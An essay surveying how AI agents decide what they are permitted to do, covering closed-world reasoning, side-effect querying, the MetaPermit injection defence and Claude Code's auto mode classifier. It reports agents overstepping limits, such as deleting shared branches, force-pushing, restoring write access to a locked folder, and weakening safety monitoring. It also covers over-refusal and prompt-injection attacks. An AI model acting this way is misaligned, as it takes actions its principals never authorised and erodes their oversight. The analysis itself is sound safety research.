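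Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* how their agent performed at Monopoly in an independent evaluation. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents, and at some point during the trial the evaluators permanently changed the game. Before any change, the agent won 76.5% of its games, while the best competing agent won 63.6% of its own games.

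The agent struggled most with new classes of objects or actions. In the most difficult of these trials, it correctly detected the change 48% of the time, compared with 24% for the best rival, but won only 28.9% of games, compared with the rival's 43.2%. When the evaluators rearranged properties and their colour groups, the agent detected the change in only 32% of the hard trials but still won 81.6% of games, because it evaluated positions using the current board layout whether or not it had flagged anything as new. The evaluators kept the individual novelties secret, so it is unclear what went wrong with the new classes.

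The rules of Monopoly settle which moves are legal. Outside a game, an agent that has noticed a change, and even worked out how to succeed after it, may still not know what it is allowed to do. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022) separates descriptive knowledge, which covers what the world is like, from prescriptive knowledge, which guides what an agent should do. Observation can correct descriptive knowledge. For example, if an agent is sending a company's files to a storage provider and the provider's server stops responding, the agent can infer that the server is down, but it can't tell from this whether the company now wants the files somewhere else.

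Tests of current agents can blur this difference. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that an agent had solved in a terminal and changed something its solution had relied on, such as where a resource was or how a tool behaved. They kept the instruction and the test for success the same and did not tell the agent about the change. Averaged over seven models, the share of tasks solved fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one benchmark, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. On the third, GPT-5.5's share fell least, from 88.8% to 79.7%, but this may understate its drop because the experiment kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once.

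Agents often found evidence of the change without working out its cause, and telling them directly what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss. Much of the difficulty was therefore in diagnosis, as in Langley's problem.

One of the four kinds of change concerned which actions were permitted. Singh and colleagues give the example of a folder that has become read-only. An agent that restores its own write access and finishes the task counts as having adapted. That is a good repair if the setting was a mistake. If the legal department had locked the folder because of a court order, the same repair would be a violation but would get the same score, so a test of this kind rewards an agent for treating a prohibition as an obstacle.

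### What fixed policies cost

An agent that never removes an obstacle also has drawbacks, which researchers have begun to measure. For example, the typed tools that Bechard and colleagues tested could not handle most of the ServiceNow tasks, even with no attacker involved.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) measured losses among agents under attack by prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While looking through Alice's transactions, the agent reads a note from an attacker, Eve, telling it to send the money to Eve. A rule that allows or forbids payments in general cannot distinguish between the two transfers, and a list of approved recipients would need an entry for everyone Alice might ever pay.

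MetaPermit avoids listing tasks or recipients. Before each tool call, a language model answers five questions with values from a fixed set:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does the tool serve the goal directly, as a prerequisite or as a mere support, or not at all?
- Does the user's request justify the arguments of the call?

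A fixed, ordered list of rules then turns the answers into a verdict. One rule denies any call whose arguments the request does not justify, which stops the payment to Eve. Another allows a call that is clear, justified and necessary, which lets the payment to Bob through. Any call that matches no rule is denied, and the agent receives the reason for each denial.

The five questions have 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible combinations of answers. The policy assigns a verdict to each, so it is complete as Jajodia and colleagues define the term. It therefore also never flags a task as new, because even the most unfamiliar request fits one of the 96 combinations.

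Ma and colleagues compared MetaPermit with an undefended agent and two earlier defences that fix much of the plan in advance. CaMeL has a model write a program for the task and keeps untrusted data from steering the program. IPIGuard creates a graph of tool calls before the agent reads any outside content, then restricts the agent to that graph. The tests used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark covering office work, travel, banking and messaging, and 60 from AgentDyn, whose open-ended tasks often depend on what the agent finds along the way. Combining the tasks with five styles of attack gave 7,545 cases for each model. Each cell in the table gives the result for Qwen3-235B, then MiniMax-M2.7. Task completion is averaged over the cases in each group.

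| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | Open-ended tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% / 72.0% | 58.5% / 47.2% | 26.5% / 2.9% |
| CaMeL | 67.1% / 41.1% | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 0.3% |
| IPIGuard | 62.4% / 47.8% | 7.3% / 0.6% | 3.1% / 0.9% |
| MetaPermit | 71.2% / 69.4% | 14.5% / 27.6% | 0% / 0.1% |

With Qwen3, all three defences roughly matched or improved on the undefended agent's performance on the AgentDojo tasks, but each cut completion of the open-ended tasks by more than half. MetaPermit cut it least, from 58.5% to 14.5%. A policy can therefore have little effect on familiar tasks and still greatly reduce completion of unfamiliar ones.

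These losses can't be treated as a count of wrong refusals, because some occurred because the model had trouble with the format that the defence required. In the MiniMax runs, Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL had often written a program that retrieved some information and then stopped, and that IPIGuard had often put planned calls into ordinary text that nothing could execute. CaMeL also scored zero on every open-ended task with both models, which may mean that it was a poor fit for that benchmark. Trouble with the format can't fully explain those zeros, since CaMeL completed 67.1% of the AgentDojo tasks with Qwen3.

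The closest measure of refusals is a smaller test of MetaPermit on 70 attack cases, chosen because they had involved denials. In runs where a denial occurred, the agent completed the user's task 50% of the time when it received the reason, and 32.5% of the time when it received only a generic message that the call had been denied. Some of those denials correctly stopped an attack, so the remaining failures don't all come from refusing something the task needed. One likely source of wrong refusals is the question about arguments. The model is told to reject a value that appears only in outside content and that the request doesn't need, but in an open-ended task it may be hard to tell what the request needs.

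MetaPermit rarely made the other kind of error, allowing harmful actions. The 0.1% for MiniMax comes from six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, and no harmful call went through. The researchers also submitted 95 malicious calls directly, along with text that revealed the rules and told the model which answers to give. The text changed the answer about risk in 16.8% of cases, but the rules denied all 95 calls. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of attacks succeeded, down from 9.0% without a defence.

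Those figures cover only harm that an attacker planned and a benchmark could check, so they leave out damage an agent does while following its user's request, as when the office agent copies a salary file into a store that emails its contents to a law firm. MetaPermit's verdicts also vary, so a needed action may be permitted one time and denied the next. When the researchers repeated 50 queries 20 times each, 42% of the queries got the same verdict every time, compared with 32% when a model simply chose between permitting and denying.

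If the manager told the office agent to upload the archive and named the provider, MetaPermit would probably allow it. The manager wants an action, the goal is clear, the upload serves it directly, and the destination comes from the request. None of the five questions covers whether the manager has the authority to send company files to an outside firm. MetaPermit is designed for users to add their own questions, so the company could add "is the destination an internal store?" The language model would then have to answer that question before every upload, even though the specification leaves it open.

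## Can an agent assume completeness only where it has been checked?

An agent can treat its records as complete on some matters and leave the rest open. After listing the files in one folder, for example, it knows that the folder holds no others, though it may know nothing about other folders. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) built a planner called XII around such knowledge, which they call local closed-world information. XII controlled a "softbot", a software robot that sent commands to a UNIX shell.

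### Two databases and a lookup

XII keeps facts in one database. A second database records the matters on which the first is complete. An entry LCW(Φ) in the second means that every true instance of the pattern Φ is in the first. To find out whether a simple statement is true, the planner goes through up to three steps:

1. If the statement is in the database of facts, return the truth value recorded there.
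2. If it is missing, but the second database implies that the facts on this matter are complete, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

Suppose the softbot runs the command "ls -a" on the folder /tex and gets back paper.tex and proofs.tex. It records that both files are in /tex and adds the entry LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)), which means it knows of every file f in /tex. It now answers "false" when asked whether foo is in /tex, but "unknown" when asked about a folder it has never listed. The single entry replaces an infinite number of negative facts. Golden and colleagues point out that the agent is not making a closed-world assumption here, because running the command gave it complete information.

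The entry is only as reliable as the listing. Without "-a", the command leaves out files whose names begin with a dot, so its output would not justify closing the folder. A storage service may also return a long listing one page at a time, and an agent that stopped after the first page would close the folder too early.

Tasks that contain the word "all" depend on this kind of knowledge. An agent that has moved every archive file it knows of cannot conclude that it has moved the whole archive, because there may be others. XII has two main ways around this. It can use a command that applies to everything in a folder without knowing what the folder contains, or it can first get a complete listing and then handle the files one by one.

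### How a closed matter reopens

A planner's complete knowledge can become incomplete through information loss or domain growth. Suppose the planner knows the length of every file in /papers. If it compresses one of them, it loses information because it no longer knows that file's length. If it moves a new file into /papers without having measured it, the domain grows to include a file whose length it doesn't know. Moving a file out leaves its knowledge complete, since it still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

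XII checks for such clashes while planning. If one step would spoil the completeness that a later step relies on, XII can reorder the steps so that the disruptive one comes before the listing or after the listing's last use. It can also "shrink" the area it treats as closed by making sure that the affected file falls outside it. For instance, if a later step needs only the lengths of the PostScript files, a new file of another type makes no difference. When domain growth adds a file, XII can "enlarge" the closed area by looking up what it doesn't know about that file, without measuring the whole folder again.

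These repairs work only for changes that XII makes or learns about. Golden and colleagues assume that nothing else makes XII's information outdated without XII detecting it, and that the world changes more slowly than XII plans and acts. The midnight clean-up script would break this assumption. The softbot relaxed it somewhat by giving entries in both databases expiry times and recovering from errors caused by outdated information.

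### What the softbot saved

Golden and colleagues ran the softbot with and without this method on two sets of problems, which included finding a file of more than 5,000 words that contains "theorem".

| Problems | Local closed-world information | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | With | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22, of which 13 solvable | Without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
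| 14, all solvable | With | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14, all solvable | Without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Without the method, the softbot hit the limit of 100 CPU seconds on eight problems in the first set and one in the second, so the table understates the difference. Much of the gain in the first set probably came from the nine problems that had no solution, because an agent that knows it has looked everywhere can give up instead of trying other ways to look. On the set where every problem had a solution, the method cut the steps by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 13 on the first set.

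Etzioni et al. (1997) report in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* that a later version cut the number of actions by a factor of one hundred. Their inference method is sound but incomplete, meaning any "false" it returns is justified, but it sometimes returns "unknown" where "false" would also be justified. It made over 99% of the desired inferences, and a missed one only makes the agent look for something unnecessarily.

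### Closing a matter for one question

Later researchers developed more expressive ways to state where an agent's information is complete. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, 2000) allows limited use of "not" and "or" in these statements and gives an inference method that finds every conclusion that follows, in polynomial time. It leaves open how to update what is assumed complete as the world changes. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) achieves complete and efficient reasoning even when the set of objects is unknown or infinite.

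A contextually closed query attaches the closed-world assumption to the query instead of the database. Doherty, Kachniarz and Szałas, in *Using Contextually Closed Queries for Local Closed-World Reasoning in Rough Knowledge Databases*, give each query three parts: the question, a set of constraints that must hold, and a policy that names the relations to close. The database stays open, and another query can close different relations or none.

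Doherty and colleagues give the example of a drone that watches a region for moving vehicles. The constraint is that the drone sees every moving vehicle in the region, except those of a colour its camera cannot pick out. The policy closes the relation "seen". The ground operator has reported a car in the region with a colour the camera can pick out, but the drone has not seen it move, so the answer to the query is that this car is not moving. The drone has also detected a moving car without making out its colour or location. Whether that car counts as seen in the region remains unknown, even though the policy closes "seen". No known algorithm answers all such queries quickly, but they identify practical classes that take only polynomial time.

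The office agent could apply this flexibility to its list of internal stores. It should treat the list as closed when deciding where it may send a file, but as open when searching for stray copies of the payroll file, which may be on drives that nobody listed.

### Asking which side effects are allowed

Permissions can have the same three statuses as facts. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), by two members of the XII group, takes a step in this direction. In one of its scenarios, a softbot told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Weld and Etzioni propose "dont-disturb" constraints, which take priority over orders, and weaker "restore" constraints, which require the agent to tidy up afterwards unless the order rules that out. If a constraint protects files without a backup, the planner has to back up a file before deleting it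 or find another plan. But the agent may change anything that no constraint mentions, so this is default permit applied to side effects.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, chose the opposite default and let the agent ask the user. They describe the world by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open, and sort these into three groups. The agent knows it may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It treats the unknown features as locked until the user says it may change them. This amounts to default deny, except that the agent keeps undecided cases separate from forbidden ones, so it knows which refusals an answer could lift.

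In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another part of a building. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. Two other routes require moving a box and opening a door, and a slower one goes round the boxes but still requires opening the door. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the door.

Asking about every unknown feature would be "unbearably tedious to the user", so the robot first works out which ones matter. It plans as though all of them were free to change and notes which ones the best plan would change, here the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet locked, notes the box and door that the next-best plan would change, and continues with other combinations until no new features turn up. This leaves four features worth asking about: the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot never needs to ask about the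 third box or the outside door, because its best plan would leave them unchanged whatever the user answered.

### Choosing the question

Suppose the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. Write Q for the features it asks about, C for the features the user would allow it to change, and u(Q, C) for the value of the best plan that is safe after the answer. The maximum regret of asking Q is

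MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

where Q′ is any other question about k features. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which requires no estimate of how likely the user is to agree.

Suppose the robot has a permitted route that takes ten minutes. Crossing the carpet would take four minutes and moving a box would take seven, but the robot may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the box is free, so it loses 10 − 7 = 3 minutes compared with asking about the box. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet is free, so it loses 10 − 4 = 6 minutes. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

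Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. It always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and took less time than checking every possible question. A greedy method often did as well when the question could cover only a few carpets, but did less well than the algorithm as that number grew. When the question could cover nearly all the carpets, even a random choice was good.

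The robot may also start with no safe plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have it ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It needs an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free, and it tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

Their worked example fits the archive well. Suppose the office agent could upload the files during working hours, which would slow the office network, or compress them and upload them at night, which would change their format. Either way, the company's files end up with the new provider. The agent puts the chance that the company accepts the provider at 50%, and the chance that it accepts each of the other two effects at 60%. Starting with the likeliest "yes", the agent would ask about the network first and need 2.24 questions on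 average. If it asks about the provider first, the expected number is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.7

because half the time the first answer is "no" and rules out both plans. If the answer is "yes", the agent asks about the network, and asks about compression only if it may not slow the network.

Finding the exact best order of questions takes too long when there are many features. With 14 carpets, the researchers' program took about 41 seconds per question. The researchers therefore devised two faster rules that favour questions likely to bring the robot closer to a safe plan or to a proof that none exists. In simulations, both rules came close to the best possible order.

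### What looking can settle, and what it cannot

On Wednesday, the office agent can settle several questions itself. It can list the files in the old provider's space to find out what the archive contains, add up their sizes, and check how much room the internal stores have.

Current agents do not always check before acting. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failed runs of language-model agents on the benchmarks ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. In 8 of 30 failures on ALFWorld and 11 of 30 on AppWorld, the agent had acted without getting the information it needed. In one common pattern, an agent did what it could with the functions it had already seen and never checked whether the task needed others.

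The agent can also read the list of internal stores, but it can't tell from the list whether any are missing. A store is internal because someone with authority decided it was, whereas a folder's contents are a fact about the folder. Only someone with that authority can settle whether the list is complete, by confirming it as it stands or adding the new provider.

Suppose the IT department approves the provider, and on Thursday a colleague saves another file in the archive. This is domain growth, but XII's repairs would not help, because the agent did not make the change and has no record of it. If the agent relies on Wednesday's listing, it will report on Friday that it has moved everything, and the new file may disappear when the contract ends. The agent could instead give the listing a short expiry time, or list the folder again after the last upload and deal with any new files. A more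 reliable solution is for the IT department to make the archive read-only until the move is over, so that the agent can correctly assume there are no unseen changes.

The new file may also raise the question of permission again. If it is a contract that a court has ordered the company to leave in place, Wednesday's approval was not meant to cover it, and the agent cannot find that out by measuring the file. Zhang and colleagues' later model excludes such cases because it assumes that features change only when the robot changes them.

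### The cost of a question

Zhang and colleagues count the questions an agent asks, but an agent with a deadline also has to consider how long the replies take. If each reply takes half a working day, asking three questions in turn takes a day and a half. Sending all three in one message takes half a day, though some of the answers may turn out to be unnecessary. The office agent might sensibly ask one question at a time on Monday and send everything together on Thursday. It may also need answers from different people, such as the IT department about the provider and the legal department about court orders, whereas the robot has a single user who can answer everything.

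Language models can ask for information they don't need even when they have been told which records are complete. Belardinelli and colleagues gave their six models a version of the test where they had to approve a request, deny it or ask for information. When a complete record already justified a denial, five of the models still asked between 21% and 46% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick never did. In another version, the instructions first declared every record complete, then narrowed this to a few records. When those few still included the relevant record, the models wrongly went back to answering "unknown" in 0% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

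Those mistakes waste people's time, but the opposite mistake, treating a gap in a partial source as proof of absence, can be dangerous. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this in about 30% of the relevant cases when the evidence came from one complete and one partial source. An agent that did this with a partial register of locks would move locked files. The lookup takes only three steps, so an ordinary program could do it and leave the language model to choose what to look up.

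*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small models on what their tools do, then tested them on tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. None of the trained versions learned to ask which one.

### Features that nobody represented

An agent can ask about a feature only if its model of the world includes it. Zhang and colleagues assume that somebody has given the robot its features and that the user understands them. For a feature in the model, "unknown" has the same effect as "locked", so the method denies changes by default. A feature that nobody thought to include has no status, so the method permits the agent to change it by default.

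*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because the agent's model leaves out that effect. The paper proposes that the agent learn from the user's feedback, or that people alter its surroundings to reduce the harm. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing or foreseeing the effect. A user can see the dirty rug, but a manager watching the office agent copy a file would not see the email that the mail server sends automatically.

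An agent might instead add missing features to its model by itself. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) uses a language model to propose what a robot's model lacks and how to check it, but assumes that the task instructions already contain the missing concepts. In the archive example, the manager's request mentions a new provider, so such an agent could add the provider to its model and ask about it, but the request does not mention the accounting system that looks for its invoices in the archive.

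A broader question, such as "does anything else use these files?", might reveal the accounting system if it reached the right person. The agent could also look for traces of other uses. If the old provider logs which programs open which files, the accounting system will probably appear in the log, and the agent can then ask about a feature that nobody had represented. But a program that opens the archive only for the annual audit may not appear in a log that goes back three months.

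## Can a judgement of what the user authorized replace the list?

An employee who moved the archive by hand would not know everything that depends on it either, and would have no complete list of permitted actions. Employers can keep job descriptions short because they expect people to work out the rest. Similarly, an agent, or a second program that checks it, could judge whether the user had authorized each action instead of looking it up on a list.

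### Why contracts leave gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws the case for using judgement instead of a list from the economics and law of contracts. A complete contract would fix an agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have accepted for decades that people can rarely write one. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting a term for each may cost more than it is worth, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on facts nobody can verify. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then.

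Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about reward functions, the formulas that score outcomes for a learning agent, but their reasons apply equally to lists of permitted actions. In their main example, a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could lead to a bill, dismissal, a bad reputation or embarrassment. Lawyers call such an unwritten obligation an implied term. Shared norms settle most implied terms before any dispute arises,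 and courts settle many of the rest.

The argument's two premises are that a specification will always have gaps and that incomplete contracts work only because something outside them fills the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will likewise need norms from outside the specification. The vase example supports this conjecture even under default deny, because the agent breaks the vase as a side effect of a permitted action.

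The argument is weaker for machines than for people. People respect implied terms partly because courts and colleagues can punish them for breaking them, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such punishment seems hard to transfer to AI. They suggest a substitute modelled on guilt, in which the agent assigns a penalty to any action it predicts a community would condemn.

### When the gap-filler is wrong

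Whatever fills the gaps can make mistakes, and people can dispute its answers. Much of the material for this objection comes from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves, who note that people keep some terms out of contracts because complexity brings more disputes and more errors by courts. In their variations on the vase example, the robot may be unable to finish in time without breaking the vase, the boxes may hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, or the vase may be sacred to those patients. They accept that such cases have no easy answer, and they think building a community's values into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They instead want an agent that can predict how the people around it would judge an action.

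An agent could correctly predict what the manager and the IT department would each say about uploading the archive and still not know whether to do it, because they may disagree. The manager may think that a request to move the archive includes permission to use the new provider, while the IT department thinks that only it can approve an outside firm.

In such cases, economists ask who holds the control rights, meaning the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Default deny leaves these rights with the company, and default permit gives them to the agent. If the agent instead judges what the company would want, it holds the rights in practice whenever nobody checks its judgement.

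The parties to a contract also expect whoever fills the gaps to be neutral. An agent trained to finish tasks may be too ready to conclude that it has permission for the next step. One remedy is to have a separate program make the judgement.

### Auto mode's three tiers

The most fully documented program of this kind is auto mode in Claude Code. By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to answer most of these requests automatically, and on 14 August began making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

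Auto mode handles actions in three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except where a rule is broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
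3. Everything else goes to a classifier, here a language model with written instructions for deciding what to block. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier's first stage quickly outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding. The classifier's instructions are to check the action against more than twenty block rules, then a few exceptions, and then what the user has authorized.

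Auto mode treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete all that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this too, since the job could have belonged to somebody else.

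This is a closed-world assumption about authorization, applied to an open-ended action space. Nobody has to list the possible commands, but the classifier treats a command as unauthorized unless the user's messages authorize it. A language model judges what follows from the record, without the proof that Reiter's version requires.

In practice, the rule matters mainly for dangerous actions. Applied literally, it would stop almost everything, because a coding agent chooses nearly all its commands itself. Anthropic says it aims to catch dangerous actions that don't match what the user wanted and let the rest run. Auto mode therefore comes close to default permit for harmless actions and default deny for dangerous ones.

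The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot argue the classifier into approving an action, and instructions planted in a web page never reach the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that received everything did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overreached. One that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

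Leaving out the tool results can cause a classifier like this one to block actions the user authorized. Suppose the manager writes "move the archive to the new provider", and the office agent finds the provider's address in an email. The classifier would receive a request to upload company files to an address that appears in none of the manager's messages. It could not distinguish an address the agent had looked up from one it had invented, and would probably block the upload.

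Naming the provider might not be enough either. The classifier also relies on a list of trusted places that count as inside the user's environment. By default the list contains only the code project in use, and users can add other services. Anthropic has since added a rule that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, even on request. If the rule covered the archive, somebody would have to add the provider to the list or do the upload outside auto mode. Auto mode thus replaces much of the list of actions with a judgement but keeps a list of trusted places.

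When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user. If the agent is running without a screen, nobody can respond, so the program ends.

### Danger recognized, consent misread

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

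| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets dangerous actions through more often. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a task of 500 calls would have two wrong blocks on average. One retry is usually enough after each, because the agent tends to find another way.

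The 17% figure is much less certain. It corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized. For example, a user writes "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. The agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the earlier history of the change. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but accepts "clean up" as permission for it. In other cases, it treats the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic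 tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Better knowledge of what commands do would therefore not prevent most of these misses, because "clean up" is vague about force-pushing, much as "internal store" is vague about rented space. A stronger model might understand users better, but sometimes the user never thought about force-pushing and so has no intention to infer. In those cases, only asking the user can settle whether it is allowed.

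This also happens outside coding assistants. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### What happens when people approve every action

The agent could instead ask the user each time, but people who receive too many requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of those commands may have been safe, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when they looked more closely.

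A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

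Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so they caught about 5% of its misses. Having a tired person check whatever the classifier lets through would therefore add little safety.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics that helps explain the result. Formal authority is the right to make a choice, and real authority is the ability to get that choice carried out in practice, which requires information. Someone who approves a sixtieth command without reading it has formal authority but hardly any real authority.

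The experiment may exaggerate the difference. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage their own code, so they may have been less careful than at work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is in judging actions that the user seems to have approved.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are not rates for ordinary sessions.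 Users had also chosen their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Outside testers have also examined auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections on three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so most of the protection comes from the models themselves. The same test shows the effect of a reviewer more clearly in a rival product. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time when Codex's own automatic reviewer checked its actions.

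Anthropic was testing its own product, paid for the outside work, and promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work longer without interruption. But it also published the unflattering 17% figure, conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The evidence is fairly strong that the classifier is safer than a person clicking through requests. Anthropic didn't compare it with a narrow list of permitted actions, though, so the tests don't show that judgement is safer than a list where a list would do the job.

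### An agreed scope of autonomy

OpenAI also expects the agent itself to judge what the user has authorized. The Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has included principles for agents since September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an agent should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, like a consultant working under a contract. It may act only if the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should also control its side effects by preferring reversible actions, keeping disruption low and telling the user about anything irreversible.

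This is looser than auto mode's rule because the word "implicitly" allows implied terms. An office agent asked to move the archive could infer that it may compress the files. It is harder to know whether the manager's request implicitly covers an outside firm that the IT department hasn't approved.

The latest version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the aim is good judgement in situations that instructions don't address, together with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

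The new version warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which makes a model of little use in cases nobody fully anticipated. The other is privately deciding what somebody "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with the model's own. The model should instead point out overlooked consequences and let the person decide. It may predict what the user would eventually choose but must not treat the prediction as a choice already made. Even if the office agent is 90% sure the company would accept the new provider, the company has not yet accepted it. The agent also may not get around a restriction indirectly, such as by asking another agent to do the upload.

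The principle about side effects has changed from a root-level rule, which nobody can override in a conversation, to a user-level rule, which the user can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already do.

The Model Spec also ranks the sources of instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If the company had written "use no outside providers" into the office agent's instructions, that rule would outrank the manager's request. But a ranking resolves conflicts, and nothing conflicts with the request because the company's rules don't mention outside providers. The agent therefore has to judge what the user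 and the company have agreed to.

The Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants its models to do. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The Spec therefore can't show how often an agent misjudges what the user authorized, which Anthropic tried to measure for auto mode.

### Approving a region of actions in advance

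A company can also approve general conditions in advance, so that the agent needs neither a list of individual actions nor a fresh approval each time. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions that meet such conditions a delegation envelope. If A is the set of available actions and K is the agreed set of conditions, the envelope is

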